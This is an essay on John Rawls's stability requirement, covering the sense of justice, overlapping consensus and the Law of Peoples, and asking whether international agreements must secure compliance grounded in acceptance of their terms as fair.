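# Rawls's Stability Requirement and Voluntary Compliance with International Agreements

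## What is Rawls's stability requirement?

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher who called his theory of social justice "justice as fairness". He held that a conception of justice, a set of principles for assigning rights and dividing the benefits of cooperation, must be stable. People who live under the principles must come to accept them and comply for that reason, not only because complying benefits them or lets them avoid punishment. Rawls developed this requirement for a single society. Whether it also applies to agreements among states depends on what it demands and why he thought a just society would meet it.

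Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, starts from a thought experiment called the original position, in which free and rational people choose the basic terms of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". None of them knows their own class, talents or idea of a good life, so they cannot choose terms that favour themselves. Rawls argued that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst off the most, a condition called the "difference principle".

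Rawls writes early in *A Theory of Justice* that a scheme of cooperation must have "its basic rules willingly acted upon", and that when people break the rules, forces must exist that prevent further violations and tend to restore the scheme. A scheme can therefore be stable even if people sometimes break its rules, as long as it recovers.

A government can survive in a society that is not stable in this sense. *Stability and equilibrium in political liberalism* (Weithman, 2023) gives the example of a contemporary democracy that keeps its constitution while many of its citizens vote for candidates who violate democratic norms or curtail voting rights. Its institutions last, but the society drifts away from the principles that made it even moderately just.

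### Why a fair agreement might still unravel

Rawls's argument has two stages. The parties in the original position first choose principles on their merits. Rawls then asks whether a society that lived by those principles would keep them. If it were too likely to abandon them, that would be a reason to reconsider the choice. Manolatos (2018) points out in *Rawlsian Stability and the Hazards of Envy* that Rawls also used stability to compare conceptions of justice, preferring the more stable of two when other things were equal.

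The choice behind the veil shows that everyone does better if all comply than if nobody does, but not that each person does best by complying. On Weithman's reading, Rawls worried about a society-wide prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all defect than if all comply.

When a town rations water during a drought, a household that is sure of its neighbours' restraint can water its garden anyway, and the reservoir will hardly drop. This is the free-rider problem, in which a party gains most by breaking the terms while others keep them. Another household has no wish to cheat but suspects that its neighbours run their sprinklers at night. It gives up too, because its own sacrifice would achieve nothing. This is the assurance problem, in which parties who are willing to comply if others do will hold back unless they trust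 the others to comply. Unlike free riders, they have a motive to comply and lack only information. In practice, the free-rider problem worsens the assurance problem, because a known temptation to cheat gives people good reason for suspicion. Rawls thought that lack of assurance does the most damage where it is dangerous to be the only one keeping the rules, and his example was disarmament agreements.

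Rawls's remedy is the sense of justice, a settled desire to act on fair terms because they are fair. A person who has it does not run the sprinkler at night even if nobody could find out. But she complies only if she believes that others will do their part, a condition the political theorist George Klosko stresses in *Rawls, Weithman, and the Stability of Liberal Democracy* (2015). Citizens therefore need to have a sense of justice and to know that their fellow citizens have one too. Rawls called that shared knowledge a great public asset.

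### How people acquire a sense of justice

In Part III of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that people who grow up in a "well-ordered society" would acquire the desire to act justly and would want to keep it. In such a society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that others do too, and the main institutions satisfy those principles and are known to do so. Rawls describes moral development in this society in three stages, which he sums up in three psychological laws.

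Under the law for early childhood, if family institutions are just, and parents love their child and show it by caring for the child's good, the child comes to love them in return. If a father tells his daughter not to hit her brother, follows the rule himself and comforts her when she breaks it, she will begin to obey it out of love and trust. She cannot yet judge whether the rule is a good one. Rawls called this stage the morality of authority.

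Once she has formed these attachments, she joins groups such as a school class, a football team and later a workplace, where she can develop what Rawls calls the morality of association. If the arrangement is just and its members know it is just, she develops friendly feelings and trust towards them as she sees them do their share. For example, a new player notices that her teammates train in the rain and cover for her mistakes, and she begins to feel that she would let them down by staying at home.

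Under the remaining law, she moves from loyalty to people to loyalty to principles, a stage Rawls called the morality of principles. She acquires the corresponding sense of justice when institutions are just and publicly known to be just, and she recognises that she and those she cares for benefit from them. For example, a woman whose mother recovered in a public hospital and whose brother received a fair trial comes to value the principles behind both institutions and wants them to apply to strangers too.

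Rawls's psychological laws rest on reciprocity, since people respond to evident good will with good will. Each law applies only when institutions are just, so the laws don't support the idea that people will come to endorse any terms they live under for long enough. The laws also reinforce one another. Barbosa (2021), in *A estabilidade da concepção de justiça e sua relação com as democracias*, traces what Rawls called inherent stability to this loop: a firmer sense of justice makes people more reliable in doing their part, and seeing this reliability arouses stronger friendship and trust, which strengthens the sense of justice again.

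Rawls thought his principles of justice would be more stable than utilitarianism, the view that institutions should maximise total or average welfare. Some citizens of a utilitarian society might have to accept worse lives so that others could gain more. They would need selfless benevolence to support this arrangement willingly, and Rawls thought such benevolence fits human nature less well than reciprocity does.

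Rawls described his account of moral psychology as rather speculative, and as a sketch of one path among several. Klosko asks what share of the population would complete this moral development, and whether something like a consumer culture would keep some people from doing so. No well-ordered society has ever existed, so nobody has been able to check.

### Why a just person would want to stay just

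People who acquire a sense of justice might still come to regard it as a burden, much as an adult can regard guilt from her upbringing as something to get over. Rawls responds to this worry in the last chapter of *A Theory of Justice* by arguing for "congruence", the fit between acting justly and a person's own good.

Rawls imagined a citizen choosing between two policies. She can weigh justice against her other aims case by case, and cheat when she has enough to gain, or she can give her sense of justice standing priority and rule out injustice even when she would benefit from it. Rawls argued that in a just society she would choose priority. Manolatos sets out the four desires on which the argument rests. The citizen wants to express her nature as a free and equal rational being, and to take part in forms of social life that draw out her talents and other people's. She wants to avoid the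 psychological strain of hypocrisy, which someone who cheats while professing justice has to endure every day. She also wants ties of friendship, which her injustice might damage, because in a society where institutions connect everyone she cannot be sure that the victims will be strangers.

The argument for a citizen to give priority to justice holds only if her fellow citizens do the same. Rawls wrote that her policy is the "best reply" to the similar plans of her associates, and Weithman reads the phrase literally, as a term from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which nobody could do better by switching alone, given what the rest are doing. In Rawls's case the strategies are whole plans of life, and when each citizen gives priority to justice, none has sufficient reason to stop. Citizens who want to give justice this priority no longer count what they could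 get by cheating as a gain, so they don't face a prisoner's dilemma.

Manolatos objects that this reading leaves out envy, to which Rawls gave three sections of the same part of the book. An envious person will give up something of his own to deprive others of what they have. He is not free-riding, and better assurance that others will comply would not make him less envious, so Rawls needed a separate answer. Rawls argued that where citizens enjoy equal basic rights, their self-respect rests on equal citizenship and not on their place in the income distribution, and that the worse off can accept the advantages of others more easily when they benefit too. Weithman makes this part of the congruence argument, since people who do not need extra wealth for their self-respect have less to gain from cheating. This fairly describes one effect of the absence of envy, but Manolatos seems right that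 it does not cover the whole danger, because resentment at a lawful inequality can turn people against a scheme in which nobody has cheated.

### What coercion is for

Weithman's *Why Political Liberalism?* (2010) distinguishes inherent stability, the kind just described, from its main rival, imposed stability. A society is inherently stable when its members' own sense of justice keeps it just and restores it after disturbances. Stability is imposed when penalties make defection unprofitable. This was the solution of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that only a sovereign with overwhelming power could keep people to their agreements.

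Rawls nonetheless kept courts, police and penalties in his just society. Citizens cannot inspect one another's motives or tax returns, but a credible penalty lets each of them assume that the others are paying. This removes a willing person's main reason not to pay. Penalties can have this effect even if the state almost never imposes them, and Rawls expected that it seldom would. He said that their main purpose was to secure citizens' trust in one another.

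In a 2015 exchange, Klosko and Weithman debated, among other questions, whether the only purpose of penalties is assurance. Klosko accuses Weithman of implying that it is, and Rawls's text favours Klosko. Rawls conceded that even in a just society, a sense of justice would not be a good for some people. Such people comply because they must, and Rawls added that the more of them there are, the greater the danger of instability and the need for penalties. For them, the penalty is simply a deterrent. The same fine may reassure a willing taxpayer and deter an unwilling one, and an observer who sees both pay cannot tell which effect led each to pay.

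Klosko's larger complaint is that Weithman offers a "false dichotomy" between a society that runs on justice and one that runs on force. Actual liberal democracies run on a mixture, and in the seventy years after the Second World War they faced almost no political opposition outside the law. He cites estimates of voluntary tax compliance:

| Country | Year | Estimated voluntary compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
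| United States | 2006 | 83.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2003 | 78.0% |
| Austria | 2003 | 74.8% |
| Germany | 2002 | 67.7% |
| Italy | 2002 | 62.5% |

These numbers show that a good deal of compliance occurs without anyone forcing it in the particular case, but we can infer little from them about motive. Taxpayers who pay promptly count as complying voluntarily whether they do so because they think the tax is fair or because they fear an audit. Klosko leaves open how far taxpayers' attitudes match the reasons Rawls wanted.

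In *Reply to Professor Klosko* (2015), Weithman answered that Rawls cared about the stability of conceptions of justice, while Klosko was discussing the stability of regimes. Klosko's rejoinder, *Stability* (2015), accepts the distinction but denies that Rawls kept to it. Rawls's general definition of stability, under which a disturbed system returns to equilibrium through its own forces, fits institutions as well as ideas. Klosko also thinks Rawls believed that when people support a conception of justice for its own sake, the resulting spirit of cooperation is enough to overcome society-wide prisoner's dilemmas. This stronger view combines claims about psychology and about how societies work, and Klosko finds the combination utopian. He quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who remarked that Rawls's just society is unlike any that has ever existed, because self-interest never moves its citizens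 or legislators.

The dispute matters for the theory because Rawls came to rely more on stability. His late book *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) compares his two principles with a rival that keeps the equal liberties but replaces the difference principle with a guaranteed minimum income. The rival protects people from the worst outcomes and offers larger shares on average, so much of the case against it has to rest, as Klosko argues, on the claim that it would be less stable. That claim is hard to defend if ordinary democracies are already stable.

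Barbosa defends Rawls by arguing that Rawls wanted to show that a liberal democracy could be inherently stable under ideal conditions, not to grade existing democracies. This answers the charge that Rawls dismissed every actual democracy as a regime of force, but it does not answer Klosko's doubts about the psychology. Klosko's evidence from the postwar democracies shows that a mixture of willingness and coercion can last for decades in societies where most people think the basic terms at least tolerable, but it does not show how long coercion alone would last.

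### Support from people who disagree about the good

By the time of *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls had decided that Part III contradicted the rest of his theory. The congruence argument assumed that citizens would share certain ideals, above all the Kantian ideal of expressing their nature as free and equal rational beings. But a just society protects freedom of conscience and speech, and people who use these freedoms arrive at different religions and philosophies. Many of them will not care about this Kantian ideal. The institutions Rawls defended would therefore produce citizens to whom his argument for stability did not apply.

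His new account relies on an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles from their own differing moral or religious views. A believer may support liberty of conscience because she holds that compelled faith is worthless, while a follower of Kant supports it out of respect for autonomy. The link between justice and a person's other values can also be looser than before. Weithman (2015), in *Relational Equality, Inherent Stability, and the Reach of Contractualism*, observes that in the later work these values may be congruent with the political principles, support them, or merely not conflict with them.

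Rawls offered two conjectures about why such a consensus might form. The first is that most people's moral outlooks are incomplete and loosely organised, so many citizens come to accept the principles in their constitution without asking how these fit with their other beliefs. The second is that people who do see a conflict may revise their doctrine over time if the political conception works well. Weithman, a sympathetic reader, says that Rawls gave only the barest arguments for the second conjecture.

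Public debate also contributes to stability. In *Reflections on Democracy's Fragility*, Cohen reconstructs Rawls's view that citizens learn principles of justice partly by hearing politicians argue from them. Rawls's counterexample was Germany before 1933, where in his account the parties acted like pressure groups, extracting benefits for their own supporters instead of trying to persuade a majority of what justice required. Broad allegiance to principles never formed, and Rawls thought this was fatal to the Weimar Republic. Historians would list other causes, and Cohen allows for several of them, but the case illustrates Rawls's fear that conflicts of class and interest become unmanageable when people share no standard for settling them.

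Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each party keeps only while it serves that party's interests. His example was a treaty between two states with opposed aims. The negotiators set terms that neither side would profit from breaking, but each state remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Toleration between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe was similar. Each side believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, and put up with the other only because it could not win.

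From the outside a modus vivendi and an overlapping consensus can look identical, with the same rules and the same record of compliance. Rawls located the difference in what happens when power shifts. A party to a modus vivendi that grows strong enough to impose its will has lost its reason to comply, while a party that accepts the principles as just still has it. He described the steadiness of a modus vivendi as a balance of forces, and reserved the phrase "stability for the right reasons" for a scheme that lasts because those under it come to accept its principles of justice and act on them. (Whether a balance of forces is really as precarious as he supposed is in dispute.)

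### Stability when people also disagree about justice

Rawls also conceded that free citizens will disagree about justice itself, as well as about religion and the good life, so an overlapping consensus is more likely to form around a family of liberal conceptions than around justice as fairness alone. These conceptions all guarantee certain basic rights and liberties, give them special priority, and assure everyone adequate means to use them. They differ on matters such as how high the social minimum should be.

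Weithman argues that the concession changes what "stable" can mean. He represents each possible state of a society as a point in a space with three dimensions: the extent of basic liberties, equality of opportunity, and the size of the guaranteed minimum. In Rawls's original theory, a stable society stays at the point that satisfies justice as fairness, or soon returns to it. After the concession, a society may move as majorities change, and it counts as stable if it never leaves a small region around that point.

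A Nash equilibrium no longer suits the problem. Citizens in the original theory had two strategies, to give justice priority or to decide case by case. Now each citizen can act on any of several conceptions, and may compromise or change her mind. With *m* conceptions and *n* citizens there are *mⁿ* combinations, so three conceptions and ten citizens produce 59,049. To find her best reply, a citizen would have to know the distribution of opinion, other people's preferences, and how officials will respond to the vote. Even if a unique equilibrium existed, citizens would have little chance of reaching it.

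One response is to stop looking for equilibrium. In *Is Justice a Fixed Point* (2023), Alex Schaefer describes plausible cases in which a society has no equilibrium state of justice. Schaefer proposes replacing stability with robustness, a system's ability to keep certain general desirable features while its conception of justice evolves. Weithman keeps equilibrium but weakens it. He borrows the concept of sets of strategies that are "closed under rational behavior", or CURB sets, which the economists Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull defined in 1991.

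Let *Xᵢ* be the set of liberal conceptions for which citizen *i* could vote, and let *X* be the set of all combinations in which every citizen votes for a liberal conception. Suppose each citizen is certain that all the others will vote for liberal conceptions, though she may be unsure which ones. *X* is a CURB set if, whatever she believes about which liberal conceptions they will choose, her best votes are all for liberal conceptions too. In that case, no citizen who expects the others to vote for liberal conceptions has sufficient reason to vote for anything else, so nobody does.

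Voters might have to choose between a high social minimum, a moderate one, and a programme that abandons equal liberties. A voter who favours the high minimum may switch to the moderate one when she sees that it will win. That switch would upset a Nash equilibrium, but it does not break the closure. The closure would break if some split between high and moderate made the illiberal programme a voter's best reply.

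Citizens need to know much less under this account. Each has to believe only that the others will vote for some liberal conception and that she does best to do the same. Weithman relies on some simplifications to get this result, since his citizens vote directly for conceptions of justice and then obey the law accordingly. He also shows only that the consensus is stable if the liberal family forms a CURB set, and whether it does in a given society depends on what its citizens want.

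The definition of closure refers to beliefs and best replies but not to motives, so a family of unjust policies could be closed in the same sense. To get from closure to stability for the right reasons, Weithman adds the premise that every citizen has a sense of justice that follows one liberal conception or another. Without that premise, citizens might vote for liberal policies only because each had calculated that, given how everyone else was voting, no other vote would serve their interests better. Rawls would have called the result a modus vivendi, even though the votes would be the same.

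## How does Rawls extend stability to relations among peoples?

Rawls built his domestic theory around a closed society, which people enter only by birth and leave only by death. He wanted to settle what justice requires within one society before asking how it should treat others. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) took up the second question and held international rules to the same standard of stability, with whole societies in place of citizens. He wrote the book partly to deny that peace between countries can only ever be a modus vivendi, an impression political life often gives.

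### Why Rawls writes of peoples and not states

A people, in Rawls's sense, is a politically organised society that limits its own interests out of respect for the equality of other societies. It wants security, territory, free institutions and the well-being of its citizens. It also wants other peoples to recognise it as an equal, and is ready to do the same for them. A state, as Rawls uses the word, pursues only power and advantage. It may want prestige, more territory, converts to its religion, or a stronger economy than its rivals, and it can get most of these only at the expense of other societies.

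Suppose a country upstream on a shared river could quietly take more than its agreed share of the water in a dry year. A state would work out whether the country downstream could detect this and retaliate, but a people would keep to its share even if it could profit from taking more. Like the willing citizen in the domestic theory, it would do so provided it had assurance that the other side was keeping the agreement too.

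Rawls thought that states could never achieve stability for the right reasons, because nothing in their interests would lead them to accept a just law and act on it. He may seem to have simply defined peoples as actors that keep agreements, but he argued that they get this character from their domestic institutions. Where voters control the government, an aristocracy that gains its standing through conquest no longer decides whether to go to war. The definition therefore depends on a claim about how democracies behave, and Rawls conceded that, by a very high standard, no reasonably just constitutional democracy exists yet.

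Rawls's Society of Peoples is made up of liberal peoples, which are his model case, and "decent" peoples, which are not liberal. His example of a decent people is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that reserves high political office for Muslims. It has no aggressive aims, honours basic human rights, tolerates other religions, and consults its members through bodies that represent the groups they belong to. The Society of Peoples does not include "outlaw states", which refuse to comply with reasonable international rules, "burdened societies", whose history or poverty makes a just or decent government hard to achieve, or "benevolent absolutisms", which honour human rights but give their members no meaningful say in politics.

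### The agreement among peoples

Rawls used the original position again to find the rules for this society. This time the parties represent whole peoples, and the veil of ignorance hides how large, strong, developed or rich in resources their own people is. They consider eight principles that Rawls took from the history and practice of international law, rather than choosing among rival theories of justice as the parties in the domestic version do. They see no reason to depart from these principles and argue only about how to interpret them.

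Under these principles, peoples are free and independent, and they are equal parties to the agreements that bind them. They must keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, go to war only in self-defence, observe limits on how they fight, and honour human rights. They must also assist peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent regime. Rawls argued that the parties would reject any utilitarian alternative, because no people will accept hardship for itself on the ground that another people gains more. He applied the procedure separately to decent peoples and concluded that they would adopt the same principles.

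The duty to keep treaties is on this list, so a people that came to accept the Law of Peoples would have a standing reason to keep its agreements, whatever their subject. No world government would force it to keep them. Rawls followed Kant in thinking that such a government would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire with frequent civil wars. He allowed for international organisations, which might condemn human rights violations and in grave cases impose sanctions or intervene. But peoples have no full counterpart to the courts and police that assure each citizen that everyone else will comply.

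### How peoples come to trust one another

In section 5 of the book, Rawls distinguishes stability for the right reasons from stability as a balance of forces, and explains how peoples could achieve the first through a process he calls moral learning. Peoples first honour the rules for some time and make it evident that they intend to. They recognise this intention in one another, and mutual trust develops. They also find that the rules benefit them and those they care for. Over time, they tend to accept the law as an ideal of conduct and no longer need to ask each time whether complying benefits them.

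The intention has to be evident because countries learn little from each other's compliance alone. Two neighbouring countries might agree on catch limits for a shared fishery. If fish are so scarce for five years that both fleets come home half empty, neither country learns whether the other would stop at the limit. It learns this in a year of plenty, when the other country's boats could exceed the limit but turn back.

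Advantage has a place in this process, since Rawls claimed only that stability would rest "in part" on allegiance to the Law of Peoples. A people can keep benefiting from the rules after it comes to accept them, but its acceptance should change how it responds when the benefit disappears.

The sequence resembles Rawls's moralities of association and of principles, although nothing in it corresponds to a child's love for a parent. David Reidy thinks the resemblance is deliberate. In *Moral Psychology, Stability and The Law of Peoples* (2017), he argues that the moral psychology of *A Theory of Justice* still shapes the problem of pluralism in Rawls's later books, domestically in *Political Liberalism* and internationally in *The Law of Peoples*. He traces the resemblance to the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that an individual's moral development in some sense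 parallels that of the human group.

If Reidy is right, Rawls had a stronger case for moral learning than his single paragraph on it suggests. But the paragraph inherits the doubts about the original psychology and raises a new one. A people has no mind in which trust could grow, so the learning has to take place in citizens and officials. Rawls describes how it could affect policy: citizens imagine themselves as legislators, ask which foreign policy they could justify to other peoples, and reject politicians who violate the shared principles. This gives a government tempted to cheat a reason to fear its own voters. This check works only for conduct that voters can see. It also requires citizens to care enough about foreigners to punish a breach that benefits themselves, and Rawls, who discusses this allegiance under the heading of "affinity," expected it to be stronger in some peoples than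 in others.

Moral learning among peoples is also hard to start, because peoples develop trust by watching one another comply, but a willing people complies only if it already trusts the others. Among citizens, penalties solve this problem. In a footnote, Rawls likens moral learning to the way people came to accept religious toleration, gradually and at first reluctantly. Catholics and Protestants first tolerated each other as a modus vivendi and later did so for better reasons. The comparison suggests that peoples might make the same change. An agreement that states first keep out of self-interest may then be an early stage of the stability Rawls wanted, although he doesn't explain how long the change takes or why it would happen in one case and not in another.

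### What history has to confirm

Rawls drew two conjectures from his argument. The first is that readers who are citizens of liberal societies would accept the Law of Peoples as fair, which they can check by reflecting on its principles and the reasons for them. The second is that a just society of liberal peoples would be stable for the right reasons. Reflection cannot settle this second conjecture, and Rawls said that what happens in history must confirm it.

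Rawls also said that the society of liberal peoples must prove "stable with respect to the distribution of success among them". By success he meant justice at home, secure freedoms, a rich civic culture and a decent standard of living. Countries do better or worse in these respects from one generation to the next. If one of the two fishing countries falls into a long slump while the other prospers, the struggling country has a new motive to exceed its catch limit. If it accepts the terms as fair, it will still observe the limit or openly ask for new terms, and as their fortunes diverge, relations between the two countries will remain just.

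Rawls expressly left military prowess out of his definition of success. The omission is puzzling, because a shift in power is supposed to distinguish a modus vivendi from something better. He presumably thought that satisfied peoples would have no use for a military advantage over one another. But a realist doubts this, and would want to see what a democracy does when it becomes able to dictate terms to another. Some of the most telling evidence would therefore come from such cases, which Rawls's own test does not require.

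### The reply to realists

Realists in international relations hold that world politics has not changed fundamentally since the ancient historian Thucydides described the war between Athens and Sparta. Rawls's example is the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who holds that independent actors with no authority above them have always struggled for wealth and power, and still do.

Rawls based stability among peoples on the idea of a democratic peace. People can reform their institutions to serve their own needs, and commerce, as the French philosopher Montesquieu argued, tends to make them gentler and more peaceable. A democracy that trades can buy what it would otherwise have to conquer. It has no official religion to spread. Its citizens' self-respect rests on their freedom and on what their society has achieved, and they don't need to feel superior to foreigners. Rawls thought peoples satisfied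 in these ways have no reason to go to war with each other. He called this "peace by satisfaction", a term he borrowed from the French political thinker Raymond Aron, who contrasted it with peace that rests on power or on impotence.

Aron added that such a peace lasts only if it is general, since one strong state that wants to expand can restart the competition for arms. Rawls agreed. In brief remarks on nuclear weapons, he wrote that liberal and decent peoples could effectively ban them among themselves with relative ease, because these peoples have no reason to fight one another. But as long as outlaw states exist, some peoples must keep nuclear weapons to deter them, even if liberal and decent peoples fully trust one another.

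Rawls did not claim that elections alone bring peace. His hypothesis is that peace among democracies becomes more secure the more fully each of them has certain supporting institutions:

- fair equality of opportunity, especially in education
- a decent distribution of income and wealth
- government as the employer of last resort, or other policies that provide long-term security and meaningful work
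- basic health care for everyone
- public financing of elections, and public information about policy

Rawls thought that without these, the rich tend to take control of politics, and a government may then use force abroad for purposes its citizens do not share.

Drawing on surveys by Michael Doyle, Jack Levy and other political scientists, Rawls wrote that no two firmly established liberal societies had fought each other since 1800. He called the absence of war between major established democracies as close as anything we know to a simple empirical regularity in relations among societies. He also reported Doyle's warning that such wars are not impossible and that a list of favourable cases is hardly sufficient evidence.

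The surveys do not quite test the hypothesis. Most of the studies Levy reviewed roughly defined democracy as regular elections with opposition parties, participation by at least a tenth of adults, and a parliament that controlled the executive or shared power equally with it. Rawls noted that his own definition demands much more. If countries that barely qualified as democracies already kept the peace with one another, the supporting institutions he lists may not explain it. Democracy also coincides with other factors that could explain the peace. Rawls cites a 1997 study by John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who found that trade and shared membership in international organisations also reduce conflict. During the Cold War, many democracies had a common enemy, which would have given them a reason to stay on good terms under any form of government.

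The United States helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile, which counts against the democratic peace. Rawls attributed these covert operations to a government moved by monopolistic and oligarchic interests, which acted without the public's knowledge and could appeal to national security because of the rivalry with the Soviet Union. His explanation fits his hypothesis, under which a country whose institutions fall short should behave worse. It also fits the weakness in moral learning noted above, because voters cannot reject officials for actions they don't know about. But Rawls expected to find institutional failings wherever the democratic peace breaks down, and every real democracy has some, so researchers could test the hypothesis only by rating countries on the five supports before looking at their conflicts. Rawls thought it would be difficult even to guess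 how much each support matters.

A more basic difficulty is that peace by satisfaction explains democracies' restraint largely by what they want, whereas Rawls wanted to show that a society of democracies is stable because its members accept just principles. A realist could accept the whole record since 1800 and reply that these countries kept the peace because their interests happened not to conflict. To support the conjecture about stability, the record would have to include cases in which a democracy kept a rule that it knew it could gain by breaking and had the power to break, and in which its officials and voters gave the rule's fairness as their reason. The absence of war is poor evidence of such compliance, since countries can break many treaties without going to war.

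### Do decent peoples share in the peace?

Rawls says that moral learning applies to decent peoples as well as liberal ones. But his conjecture about stability mentions only liberal peoples, and the historical record he cites concerns democracies. This leaves a gap, because decent peoples are full members of the Society of Peoples and Rawls never requires them to become liberal. If peace depends on democratic institutions, decent peoples may never have what makes liberal peoples peaceful.

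Decent peoples are peaceful by definition, because Rawls makes the absence of aggressive aims a condition of decency. A country that attacks its neighbours was never a decent people, or has stopped being one. But we can't infer from this definition how long a country that meets it would stay peaceful. Some of Rawls's reasons for the democratic peace, including the benefits of trade, also apply to decent peoples, but others do not. A liberal people has no state religion to impose on foreigners, while Kazanistan has a favoured religion and must refrain from imposing it. Kazanistan's rulers have to listen to objections and answer them, but its people can't necessarily vote them out.

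Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, applied the main explanations of the democratic peace, such as shared norms, constitutional constraints on leaders, satisfaction and economic interdependence, to decent peoples. She then looked for countries that came close to Rawls's description and chose Oman, Qatar and Singapore. She concluded that a "decent peace" has good theoretical support, but that the empirical evidence is rather weak because she found only three such regimes. Three countries form only three pairs, and small countries far apart seldom fight under any kind of government. Their relations with democracies add more pairs, but still far too few to establish a regularity like the one Rawls claimed for democracies.

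In *Peace or Justice?*, Catherine Audard (2006) calls the unresolved nature of stability and peace a major flaw in Rawls's argument. She reads him as claiming that all peaceful peoples will eventually favour democratic institutions, as if peace could not last without them, and she thinks this exposes him to the charge of cultural imperialism. Rawls did hope that decent peoples who received due respect would be more likely to move towards liberal institutions. He can defend that hope as long as peace does not depend on their making that move. If it does, decent peoples have accepted terms whose stability requires them to change. Audard also quotes Stanley Hoffmann, who reviewed an earlier version of Rawls's theory in 1995 and called its consensus "really just a modus vivendi among quite different models of society".

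### Could the Society of Peoples become a modus vivendi?

Lavender McKittrick-Sweitzer works out this suspicion in detail in *The Instability of The Law of Peoples and a Suggested Remedy* (2019), beginning with what goes wrong in a modus vivendi. She imagines a country called Haplessburg, which lacks natural resources and joins an arrangement of mutual restraint to obtain them and to avoid attack. The longer it stays, the more power it loses, until it is too weak to leave safely even though membership no longer serves its interests. A country that sees this coming may decide to fight while it still can, and stronger members that expect such a fight may strike first.

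McKittrick-Sweitzer thinks the Society of Peoples could decline into an arrangement of this kind. Rawls's principles do little to prevent extreme inequalities of power between well-ordered peoples. Under them, peoples must keep treaties but face no set consequence for breaking them. Rawls also says that a society that honours human rights is exempt from forceful intervention, including economic sanctions. A people that respected human rights could therefore break its treaties, and nobody would be entitled to punish it. Peoples that kept the rules would have no assurance that others were keeping them, and would start to put their own survival first.

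McKittrick-Sweitzer's main illustration is the "aggressive state", which respects human rights but neither consults its members nor seeks its ends peacefully. In her example, state A threatens to invade state K unless K exports its natural resources to A for free. On her reading, Rawls forbids K to respond until A attacks, which lets A extort K without penalty.

The example is weaker than the general argument. Rawls describes outlaw states as regimes that refuse to comply with a reasonable Law of Peoples, and A refuses to comply with nearly all of it. In a footnote to section 5, he adds that a liberal people may go to war when a state harshly presses it to accept terms so oppressive that no self-respecting liberal people could. This nearly describes K's position, if K is liberal, so Rawls did not overlook extortion. McKittrick-Sweitzer can still point to Rawls's statement that respect for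 human rights excludes intervention, which is hard to reconcile with the footnote.

McKittrick-Sweitzer's point about assurance is harder to answer. Rawls asks peoples to develop new institutions to constrain outlaw states, but assurance can also be lacking among members in good standing. A people might quietly exceed its catch limit, or fall behind on its payments to a common fund, without becoming an outlaw. Rawls kept penalties for comparable cases in domestic society, and he gave no reason to think that peoples need them less than citizens do. Still, McKittrick-Sweitzer goes too far when she infers that an order is inherently unstable if it could become a modus vivendi. Any order could decay under some conditions, and Rawls requires only that deviations tend to correct themselves.

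McKittrick-Sweitzer proposes a two-part remedy. First, if one state or people imposes an unjust inequality on another, the disadvantaged side could respond with sanctions or, in grave cases, military force, and third parties could do so on its behalf. She counts an inequality as unjust if the disadvantaged side did not freely accept it. Second, all reasonable citizens of all countries, including those under outlaw regimes, could take part in the public reasoning that shapes international rules. Rawls had left this reasoning to the representatives of peoples. She defends the wider participation with the principle that people should be able to influence decisions that affect them.

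Penalties for extortion would give peoples some of the assurance they lack. But the proposal also gives every country a new ground for using force and lets each judge when it applies. A government that wanted to attack a trading partner could claim that the partner had imposed its terms. Other governments would know this and might trust one another less than before. An impartial body that ruled on such claims could reduce the danger, but worldwide discussion among reasonable citizens is not such a body, and McKittrick-Sweitzer acknowledges that what it would conclude is an empirical question. A more modest proposal would penalize only breaches of agreed terms and let a body that the parties had accepted in advance decide whether a breach had occurred. This would be closer to Rawls's view of punishment as mainly a source of assurance.

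### Whose stability the theory protects

These criticisms assume that Rawls was mainly trying to make the Society of Peoples stable. Kim, in *A Stability Interpretation of Rawls's The Law of Peoples*, argues that the whole theory is organised around the stability of liberal societies themselves. On this reading, Rawls did not need a principle of global equality because liberal peoples can remain stable without one. Tolerating decent peoples helps to keep liberal peoples stable, and Kim holds that enforcing human rights everywhere and assisting burdened societies are rationally required for the same end.

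Rawls's text gives this reading some support. He describes his project as working out the foreign policy of a reasonably just liberal people, and says he considers the viewpoint of decent peoples to reassure liberal peoples that their principles are reasonable from that viewpoint too. Förster likewise reads the book as a guide for liberal societies, concerned with peace and stability before justice. The reading also makes sense of features that look arbitrary if one expects a theory of global justice, such as Rawls's willingness to accept considerable inequality within and between peoples.

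It also changes the motive for compliance. A liberal people that assists a burdened society in order to protect its own just institutions is not seeking power like one of Rawls's states, but it is not yet acting from acceptance of the Law of Peoples either. If it found an easier way to protect itself, such as closing its borders to refugees, its reason to assist would weaken, while a people that accepted the duty as fair would still have reason to assist. So if Kim is right about what organises the theory, Rawls still needs moral learning to explain why liberal peoples would keep the rules when their own stability no longer depended on it. He needs it even more for decent peoples, which have no liberal institutions to protect.

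## Does the requirement apply to a single international agreement?

If peoples accepted the Law of Peoples as an ideal of conduct, they would have a general reason to keep their treaties. Governments today negotiate without that shared acceptance. They settle one subject at a time, often with governments that Rawls would class as outlaw states or benevolent absolutisms. Anyone who thinks that each of these agreements should meet Rawls's test needs an argument that does not assume a Society of Peoples already exists. One such argument has four premises:

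1. An agreement that is meant to last must survive shifts in power, interests and technology.
2. Compliance from interest alone does not survive such shifts.
3. No outside enforcer can make powerful states comply.
4. Only acceptance of the terms as fair can keep states compliant where interest and enforcement fail.

It follows that an agreement meant to last must secure voluntary compliance, in which the parties comply because they accept the terms as fair.

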